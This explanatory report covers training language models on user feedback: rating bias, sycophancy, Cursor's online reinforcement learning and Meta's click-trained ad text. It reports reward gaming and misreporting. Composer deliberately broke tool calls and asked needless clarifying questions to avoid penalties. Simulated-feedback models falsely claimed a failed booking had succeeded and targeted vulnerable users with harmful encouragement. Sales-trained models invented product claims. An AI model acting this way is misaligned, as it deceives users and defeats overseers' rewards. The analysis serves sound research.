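The way the researchers combined the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of requests, so a needless goodbye in reply to a casual message could get a high heart score without the helpfulness model scoring it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness.

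A later Meta project was more cautious. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They concluded that models trained to predict thumbs-up and similar reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

- People often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over asking what the person meant.
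- They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of ratings from others, so the predictor can score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to the person's mood in earlier messages.

Nie and colleagues still use the predictions to help choose among candidate replies for the training data, but their main reward comes from trained annotators.

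### Who rates and who stays silent

People who rate are a small and unusual group. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using a coding assistant at Google rated about 0.6% of its replies, in 2% of conversations. Rates can be much higher when people come to try out a new system. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users of BlenderBot, Meta's research chatbot, rated something. Individual habits also differ. In a survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 5.8% of those who reported how often they gave thumbs ratings said they did so every time they used it, while 34.8% said they did so only sometimes. A shop can limit the influence of habitual raters by counting at most a few ratings per customer.

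Selection bias arises when customers' likelihood of rating a reply depends on its quality. Suppose the shop's AI sends 10,000 replies, and 8,000 satisfy the customer while 2,000 do not. If 1% of satisfied customers and 8% of dissatisfied ones rate their reply, the shop receives 80 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down. Only 33% of its ratings are positive, although 80% of its replies were satisfactory.

The shop could still compare versions of the AI if the bias were the same for each, but a new version may also change who rates. For example, a new version might satisfy only 7,500 customers but end each reply with a warm thank-you, which doubles the share of satisfied customers who rate to 2%. It would receive 150 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so 43% of its ratings would be positive, and it would look better than the old version even though it satisfies fewer customers.

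If the shop knew the response rates, it could estimate how many customers were satisfied and dissatisfied by dividing each count by its rate. In the first case, 80 / 0.01 gives 8,000 satisfied customers and 160 / 0.08 gives 2,000 dissatisfied ones. *USM* (2024) describes a similar correction for surveys in a recommendation feed, where each answer gets a weight based on the estimated chance that the person would reply. But the shop can't work out the response rates from the ratings alone, because the same 80 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down could come from 4,000 satisfied customers, of whom 2% rated, and 6,000 dissatisfied ones, of whom about 2.7% did.

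Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a live system that scored 34% by its raw ratings and an estimated 83% after correction. Their own method groups conversations by topic and combines the ratings with rough knowledge of how often people give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On a public dataset with simulated raters, its estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 22 to 33 for versions without that knowledge and 25 to 43 for the raw average. A shop can avoid most of the assumptions behind such corrections by having staff grade a random sample of replies, or by asking a random sample of customers for ratings and following up with those who don't answer.

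Missing reactions cause a related problem in training. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, but most people who like a reply never react to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with using copied text as feedback, because people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good line of conversation. A model trained on such labels learns which replies attract a reaction, which may not be the best ones.

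### Approval before the outcome is known

Collecting a rating from every customer would remove selection bias, but customers might still rate too early. A customer told that the shop will refund the cracked headphones may give a thumbs-up at once, then learn a week later that the promise was false. Asking again after the repair or refund was due would catch this mistake, but it would help less with flattery, which a customer may never recognise as a fault.

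*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more, even though its sycophancy could harm their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they discussed personal matters with an AI. Those with a sycophantic version felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people talked to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

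People may also give lower ratings to an AI that doesn't give in when they disagree. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of one model with different instructions, including a version told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, this accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet people who discussed topics such as a four-day working week with the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. The two measurements come from different tasks, and the accuracy-first version may have sounded colder, so people were not necessarily objecting to its accuracy.

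People reward flattery only up to a point. In the same study, versions told to flatter scored no higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with people often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that participants rated neutral or affirming replies above critical ones, but gave lower ratings when the replies became excessively flattering. Training on ratings may therefore make a blunt model more agreeable without making it praise people endlessly. Moderate agreement is harder for a shop to notice than excessive praise because it sounds like good service.

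### Manipulating the people who are easiest to sway

Average ratings can also conceal harm to a minority. Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the AI tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the AI mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

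In another scenario, people asked a chatbot for help with personal problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these people from their descriptions and encourage that behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A shop that read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none from this 2%.

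The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the personal-advice model, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When the researchers used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped falsely reporting success but learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to be exploitable, so their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. Later evidence from real people supports part of the argument. People preferred sycophantic replies in several experiments, and Meta's heart reward had its largest effect in emotional conversations. But those studies did not test whether a model trained on real customers' ratings learns to treat the most trusting customers differently,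 which has been shown only in simulation.

### What customers notice and experts miss

The argument for still using customer ratings, which Han and colleagues make for heart reactions, is that customers judge replies by their own goals, while annotators follow researchers' guidelines. A customer who wants companionship may value a warm reply that an annotator would mark down as padding, and a business that relied only on annotators might never find out.

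Ratings can also agree with independent judgments. Crowdworkers were more likely to call a BlenderBot message "good" if users had liked it, and much less likely if users had disliked it, than they were for other messages. OpenAI likewise found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

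Since customers miss errors that experts would catch, their ratings are most useful for judging things like tone and whether a reply answered the question. Ratings also seem safer when they are only one of several influences on training. With a weight of 0.1, the heart reward produced a smaller gain but no visible reward hacking. A company can also leave ratings out of training and use them to spot a version that customers will dislike, as Han and colleagues propose, as long as it tests accuracy and safety separately.

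Customers give a company much more useful information when they explain what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in AI replies and asked models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without the complaint and 77.9% with it, while a larger model fixed 86.3% and 95.6%. Complaints from real conversations raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89%. The real-world figures are less reliable, because the AI judge that decided whether each error was fixed agreed less with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

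An AI judge may also miss the improvement. The researchers took planted errors that the larger model had fixed only with the help of a complaint, and showed a strong AI judge the corrected reply beside one that still contained the error. The judge preferred the corrected reply only 54.6% of the time. A shop that relied on such a judge to decide whether complaints were worth using could wrongly conclude that they weren't.

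Some complaints apply only to the person who made them. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, but that doesn't mean every pasta recipe should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should change the answer for everyone. The shop would need to sort its complaints in the same way. If a customer complains that the reply left out the warranty, replies to every customer with a cracked hinge should mention it, but a request for shorter messages may apply only to the customer who made it.

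## Customer behaviour: accepted and rejected suggestions in Cursor

Few customers press a thumbs button, but nearly all of them use, change or ignore an AI's output. A company can treat that behaviour as implicit feedback. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two products this way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests, such as fixing a bug.

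### When to stay silent

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

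A wrong suggestion is distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit from the code so far, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson and colleagues explain their reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then a suggestion earns on average:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

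A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15. Showing no suggestion gives a reward of 0, so making a suggestion is better on average only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The threshold depends on the ratio between the two rewards, here three to one. A company can work out its own ratio from how much a good suggestion saves and a bad one wastes. Suppose the shop's AI drafts replies for its support staff, and a usable draft saves 60 seconds while a useless one wastes 20. If p is the probability that a draft is usable, showing it saves 60p − 20(1 − p) seconds on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. If a useless draft wasted 60 seconds, the threshold would be 50%.

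In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid poor suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

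The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement seems to be mainly fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

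### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model varies its suggestions partly at random. The size of each adjustment to the model follows from a theorem:

slope of the average reward = average of (reward × slope of ln(probability of the suggestion))

The slope is how fast a quantity changes as one of the model's internal weights changes. The average on the right counts each suggestion in proportion to how often the current model makes it. An update changes those proportions, so data collected before it no longer give the right average. For example, if the old model completed a certain line with one function 95% of the time and the new model prefers another, the old data contain very few cases of users accepting or rejecting the function the new model prefers.

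The model also learns less when it stays silent. If it never makes suggestions in some situation, it gets no feedback there, so its training data can't show whether programmers would now accept its help. Adding some randomness to when it makes suggestions reduces this problem.

Cursor therefore has to give each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each step covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests, although many produce no visible suggestion. A shop that drafts 5,000 replies a day would have only about 400 after two hours. It would have to wait much longer between steps or use a method that learns from older data, such as DPO.

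### Training the agent on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to its agent. The company had trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In the new process, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and uses these to adjust the model. It then runs the new version through tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

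Cursor hasn't published the full reward, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026) describes the two main measures of quality it uses to judge the agent in A/B tests. The first is the "keep rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether they were satisfied. It treats moving on to the next feature as a sign of satisfaction and pasting in an error report as a sign of dissatisfaction. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising earlier work made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

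In A/B tests for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, 100 dissatisfied follow-ups would become about 97. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The training probably rewarded some of the behaviour that the tests measured, as with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, so the separate check on CursorBench is important.

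### How the agent gamed the reward

During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

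The second was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the agent couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured them even when the request was clear, and the rate of edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the behaviour stabilised.

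In both cases Composer learned to get a reward of zero instead of a probable negative one. Tab also gets zero for making no suggestion, but Cursor wants Tab to stay silent when its confidence is low, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed. A shop could make the same mistake if it excluded conversations that its AI hands to staff from the training data. The AI would then learn to hand over every difficult customer.

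Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This check works only if users dislike the fault and their dislike lowers the reward. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, so those failures didn't lower the reward, and many people liked the flattery that ChatGPT's thumbs ratings encouraged.

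### What an acceptance leaves out

Programmers accept easy suggestions more often than useful ones. If they accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a ten-line function 30% of the time, the bracket earns an average of 0.65 under Cursor's simplified reward and the function 0.05, although the function saves far more typing. GitHub had this problem with Copilot, which it first optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub acknowledges in *The road to better completions* (2025) that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

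Rewarding length encourages padding. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overly long suggestions with too many comments, the explanatory notes that programmers write beside code. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments and now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code. Its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Programmers also delete or rewrite code they have accepted. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) examined a tool for writing scripts that set up and manage computers. Users initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions but later deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of those, which brought the acceptance rate down to 49.1%.

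A rejection can be misleading too, because the software often has to infer it. In RLinf's open-source imitation of Cursor's method, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer was just answering the phone. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) separates ignored suggestions from those that programmers cancel, for example with the escape key, since cancelling is more likely to indicate frustration. Even a rejected suggestion can help. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of a function's name but fills in the wrong details.

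Acceptance also depends on who is using the product. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions tended to accept more of the new ones. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) reports that junior developers are more likely to accept code from Tab, and senior developers are more likely to accept it from agents. A change in who uses a product can therefore change its acceptance rate even if the model stays the same. Random assignment in an A/B test balances the mix of users between versions, but when acceptances are used for training, people who accept almost everything will still reward poor suggestions.

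A programmer who does nothing rejects a Tab suggestion, because accepting it requires pressing a key, but keeps an agent's code, because the agent has already edited the files. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Agent users therefore keep some code they haven't examined.

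Changing the default can also change behaviour on a large scale. Schulz reports a study in which Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared organisations already using Cursor with others that weren't. After Cursor made the agent its default mode, the organisations using it merged 39% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, relative to the trend in the comparison group. The share of changes that teams later reversed did not rise significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. This is some evidence that the extra code wasn't worse, although teams reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written by Claude Code, and calls it an open question whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality.

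### Waiting to see whether code survives

A company can wait before counting a suggestion as good, but it has to decide how long. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) checked whether Copilot's suggestions were still in the code, unchanged or with limited edits, after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. The researchers tried several periods because they didn't know which was best. Acceptance rate predicted programmers' own sense of productivity better than these survival measures did. That is a reason to keep measuring acceptance, but people can feel productive while adding code they will have to repair later.

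Waiting longer for feedback catches more mistakes. A programmer may discover after a week that the agent's code fails for customers in another time zone, which a ten-minute check would miss. But with a new version every five hours, Cursor could have replaced the model more than 30 times by then, and the feedback would apply to a version that no longer exists. Cursor usually gets feedback on Composer within an hour. A company can use these quick signals for training and those that take a week to judge whether a series of updates has helped.

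Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. Teams delete good code when they cancel a feature, and they can keep bad code for years because nobody reads it. To measure survival, the seller has to keep observing a customer's code after the request, which some customers won't allow. Cursor lets users restrict how it uses their data, so the people it learns from may differ from those who choose more privacy.

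Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A user who returns after three hours to a working feature gives a more meaningful verdict than one who glances at a few lines. But the agent may have made hundreds of decisions, and one verdict doesn't show which were mistakes. Explicit comments can help identify them. In his talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes sorting users' comments and thumbs ratings by the weakness they reveal, so that later versions can address it.

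### The seller's interest in the results

Cursor's figures for Tab and Composer come from its own blog. The company designs the rewards, runs the tests and sells the product, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Gergely notes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Cursor also benefits if Composer looks cheapest in its cost comparisons. Cursor's disclosures about reward hacking are more credible because they describe failures it could have kept to itself.

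The data are also valuable beyond the editor. In July 2026, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* announced a model for both programming and office work. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained it together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor the following month, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

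A business that buys a coding agent can check the agent's quality without relying on the seller. It can use its own code history to measure how much of the agent's code remains after three months and how often that code causes faults. It can also have experienced programmers review a random sample of accepted changes without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them. If the reviewers reject many of these changes, the acceptance rate overstates the agent's quality.

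## An outcome metric: click-through rates and Facebook ad text

An advertiser's approval of an ad shows little about whether the ad will work, because the ad is meant to influence other people, whereas a Cursor suggestion is meant to help the programmer who accepts it. Advertisers therefore rely on outcome metrics, such as clicks and purchases. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a language model, AdLlama, to increase the click-through rate, which is the share of an ad's views that lead to a click. AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a Facebook tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses which suggestions to run.

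### Pairing texts from the same ad

An ad's click rate depends on much more than its wording. If a restaurant's ad gets clicks on 5% of views and an estate agent's gets 1%, the restaurant isn't necessarily better at writing ads. A model trained to predict click rates directly could score well just by recognising the type of business, and learn little about the small differences that wording makes.

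Meta already had data that largely avoided this problem. An older tool, Multiple Text Options, let advertisers write several texts for one ad with the same image, title and targeting. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. If the restaurant's two texts get click rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, and the estate agent's get 1.0% and 1.1%, each pair records which wording did better for that business, and the gap between the two businesses doesn't affect the preferences.

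The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which gave them about 7 million pairs without any annotator having to read them. But a text with twice the click-through rate of the other text in its pair counts the same as one with a slightly higher rate.

The comparison was also not fully controlled. Multiple Text Options looks for the most engaging text while the ad is running and optimises delivery accordingly. If Facebook's system showed one text mainly to people who click often, that text could win because of its audience. The researchers attribute the difference in clicks to the text, but only random assignment of viewers would rule out an audience effect. A company that runs its own tests should assign viewers at random and show both texts over the same days, since people may be more or less inclined to shop at the weekend.

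### How many views a comparison needs

AdLlama eventually raised the average click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Suppose an advertiser wants to detect a difference of that size between two texts. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of views each text needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

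Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With rates of 0.031 and 0.033, each text needs about 121,000 views. If the headphone shop's ads get 20,000 views a week, comparing two texts would take about 12 weeks.

Meta's minimum was 2,000 views. With that many views each, the better text would get 66 clicks on average and the worse one 62, and the worse one would come out ahead by chance about 34% of the time. Many of the 7 million labels could therefore be wrong.

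A model can still learn from such labels, because the errors partly cancel out over many pairs. Suppose 1,000 ads each test a question against a plain statement, and the question raises the true click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%. Leaving out ties, the question would win about 645 pairs. If wording made no difference, it would win about 500, give or take 31, so the effect is clear even though no single pair is reliable.

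Noise also lowers the reward model's measured accuracy. On pairs it had not seen, AdLlama's reward model picked the text with more clicks per view about 57% of the time, compared with 72.4% for InstructGPT's reward model on labelers' choices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but on pairs like the ones above, with 2,000 views each, even a model that always picked the better text would match the recorded winner only about 65% of the time. A company can measure its reward model's accuracy more fairly by testing it on pairs with far more views.

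In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), Chen, Ren and colleagues measured how much noisy pairs hurt DPO models trained on product titles from Alibaba's shopping platform. They tested the models on well-measured pairs. The model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the right title 52.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% for products with 101 to 500 views and 57.6% for products with more than 500. A model trained on 50,000 pairs chosen without regard to reliability wrote titles that won only 42.1% of live comparisons with titles written by people.

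To correct for this, they weighted each pair. A pair counted for more if the winner's lead was large compared with other leads for the same product. They halved the weight if the same title did not also win in a second group of shoppers who saw the same titles under the same conditions. The resulting model's titles had a 1.11% higher click rate and 1.02% higher revenue per thousand views, in relative terms, than titles written by people.

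The weights reduce the influence of luck but don't remove it. Two equally good titles will finish in the same order in both groups about half the time, so pairs with no real difference still get an average reliability weight of 0.75. Chen and colleagues also built pairs only from AI titles that had beaten the human one. If a product has ten AI titles and one human title that are all equally good, at least one AI title will beat the human one by luck in about 10 cases out of 11. Since the human title always loses in these pairs, the model could learn to avoid a human style of writing even if that style doesn't make titles worse.

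### Training AdLlama

Meta trained AdLlama by reinforcement learning on about 5.5 million texts that advertisers had written. For each one, the model wrote a variation and received this reward:

score − KL penalty − α × length

The KL penalty again keeps the model close to its starting point. The last term subtracts a fixed amount, α, for each token, because the model otherwise tended to write longer texts. If α were 0.01, for example, an extra sentence of 20 tokens would have to raise the score by more than 0.2 to be worthwhile. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a text that scores 0.2 higher than another has about a 55% chance of getting the higher click rate.

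Even with both penalties, AdLlama started to hack its reward. After a certain number of training steps, its texts became repetitive or irrelevant while its scores kept rising. The researchers therefore chose a version from earlier in training. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, to check whether the improvement was real, and had people compare a small number of texts.

The second reward model could reveal errors that the first had learned from its particular examples. It couldn't reveal a fault that attracts clicks, such as an exaggerated promise, because the fault would appear in both datasets, so only the people comparing texts could catch it. Training on outcomes greatly reduced Meta's need for human judgment, but the company still used some to decide when to stop training.

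### The live test

In 2024, Meta ran a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 US advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Text Generation gave 17,217 of them suggestions from AdLlama and 17,632 suggestions from a baseline model. Meta had trained the baseline to imitate examples of good ad text, including rewrites by people and rewrites by a larger Llama 2 model following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question".

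AdLlama raised advertisers' click rate by 6.7% in relative terms, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%. The raw rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%, but the researchers used the 6.7% figure as their main result because it adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. They also accounted for the lack of independence between views of the same advertiser's ads. A calculation that assumed a simpler pattern of variation gave a standard error a quarter as large, which would have made the result look far more certain than it was.

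Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but not more ads. They seem to have liked its suggestions more, even though Meta trained it on readers' clicks, not advertisers' choices.

This makes the click result harder to interpret. Facebook's delivery system had more variations to choose from for each ad, and that alone could raise the click rate, even if the average text was no better. The test therefore measures the effect of giving advertisers a different tool, which is what Meta needed to know, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

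The choice of baseline also limits the conclusion. The result shows that training on clicks improved on imitation, but not that AdLlama's texts beat the advertisers' own or would beat those of a much stronger 2026 model with good instructions. Meta trained AdLlama on a single round of old data. It could have fed the results of AdLlama's own ads back into training, as Cursor does with its suggestions, but the researchers left this for later. They also didn't test whether people tire of the new style, or how the variety of ads on Facebook changes when thousands of businesses use the same model.

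### Clicks in place of purchases

Most advertisers want sales. Clicks are a proxy for sales, and an ad can get more clicks but fewer sales. Suppose the headphone shop's plain ad gets 3,100 clicks per 100,000 views and 4% of those people buy, for 124 sales. A new ad that hints at a discount gets 3,300 clicks, but some of the extra visitors leave when they see the price, so only 3.7% of all visitors buy. The shop makes 122 sales and, if it pays for each click, spends more on the ad.

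Purchases are harder to learn from because they are rare. If 0.1% of views lead to a purchase and a new text raises that by 6.7%, the same formula requires about 3.6 million views per text, 30 times as many as for clicks. At 20,000 views a week, the headphone shop would need almost seven years to compare two texts. Even a large platform would have few pairs of texts with that many views, which is a strong reason to train on clicks, as Meta did. But Meta didn't report purchases in its A/B test either. Pooling results across a group of advertisers requires far fewer views from each, so a company that trains on clicks can still use sales to check the final model.

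Baidu, the Chinese search company, found a way to train on something closer to sales. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search ads using predicted conversions as a reward. A conversion is the action an advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase. The prediction model learned from clicks and conversions together, so plentiful clicks could help it make sense of the few conversions. The researchers added rewards for correctness, relevance, variety and avoiding risky claims, and tested what happened without them:

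| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per view | Text quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| Predicted conversions added | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| All rewards | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

Text quality here covers correctness, relevance and risk. Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but quality fell by a quarter and variety by more than half. Adding the other rewards corrected both problems but cut predicted conversions by more than half. Some of that loss may not be real, because the higher figure, 0.450%, comes from the same kind of prediction that the model was trained to maximise. Baidu reports no live test of the version that produced it.

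With real searchers, the full version produced 9.19% more conversions per view than Baidu's older production model. A model that had only imitated successful ads produced 5.25% more, so reinforcement learning added roughly 4%, if the two tests are comparable. Baidu's automated screening for risky or illegal claims passed 94.0% of the full version's texts, up from 82.7% for the imitation model. Using a proxy closer to the real goal therefore didn't remove the need for separate accuracy rewards.

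### When the better seller is less truthful

AdLlama's reward had no term for accuracy, and the researchers didn't report whether the claims in its ad text were true. *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, Meta's guide for developers, says that Meta gives no warranty that suggested text is accurate and that advertisers are responsible for previewing AI-generated ads. Advertisers who know the product can catch a false claim, but they may let it through if they are in a hurry or like the claim.

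El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for sales makes a model less truthful. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, each with a written biography, who read two pitches and chose which product to buy. The researchers trained the models on the pitches that most customers chose. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. An AI judge then checked 1,024 new pitches from each model for misrepresentation.

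The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but from different versions of the training. The sales figure means that the trained model won about 56% of contests against its untrained self, six percentage points more than an even split. Each customer had to buy one of the two products, so the trained model could gain sales only by taking them from the untrained one.

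The rise in misrepresentation was small in absolute terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each model, and in two of the runs both versions of Llama scored 2.54%. The whole increase came from the other run, in which the untrained model scored 1.76% and the trained model scored 2.73%.

Other results in the paper are stronger evidence. When El and Zou described customers by age, sex, education, location and income instead, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, and it was higher in every run. Average misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of customer, although some of these increases are within the variation between runs. In one case, Qwen became more deceptive while gaining almost no sales, so training on winning pitches may encourage embellishment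 whether or not it persuades customers.

The added claims were often modest. For a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while one trained version described it as "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. A customer can't tell from the pitch that this is invented. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). That supports their claim that the sales gain carries over to people, though these participants weren't spending money and couldn't check the facts. Real buyers can return a case that doesn't match its pitch, and El and Zou acknowledge that such reactions might reduce the problem.

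A reward based on clicks would miss those reactions too, because the click happens before the customer has the product. That makes the experiment relevant to AdLlama, but it doesn't show that AdLlama became less truthful. Meta could find out by comparing samples of AdLlama's and the baseline's texts with the advertisers' original claims. Before looking at click rates, the headphone shop can check each text against a list of facts about the product and reject any text that adds a claim.

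### Letting a live test choose the winner

A later project at Meta used past results to decide which texts to test, without retraining the model that wrote them. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model on one advertiser's earlier randomised experiments. As with AdLlama, they compared texts only within the same experiment, because audiences and seasons differ between campaigns. A language model then wrote five variations of a human-written text, was given the ranking model's ordering of them, and wrote five more. The researchers repeated this many times, and people reviewed the best candidates.

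The main test compared 40 of these AI texts with 10 written by people. Every text got an equal share of views at first. After each batch of results, the system gave more views to the texts that were most likely to be the best. The best AI text got 45.1% more engagement than the best human text, and in two further tests the lead was 46.7% and 36.2%.

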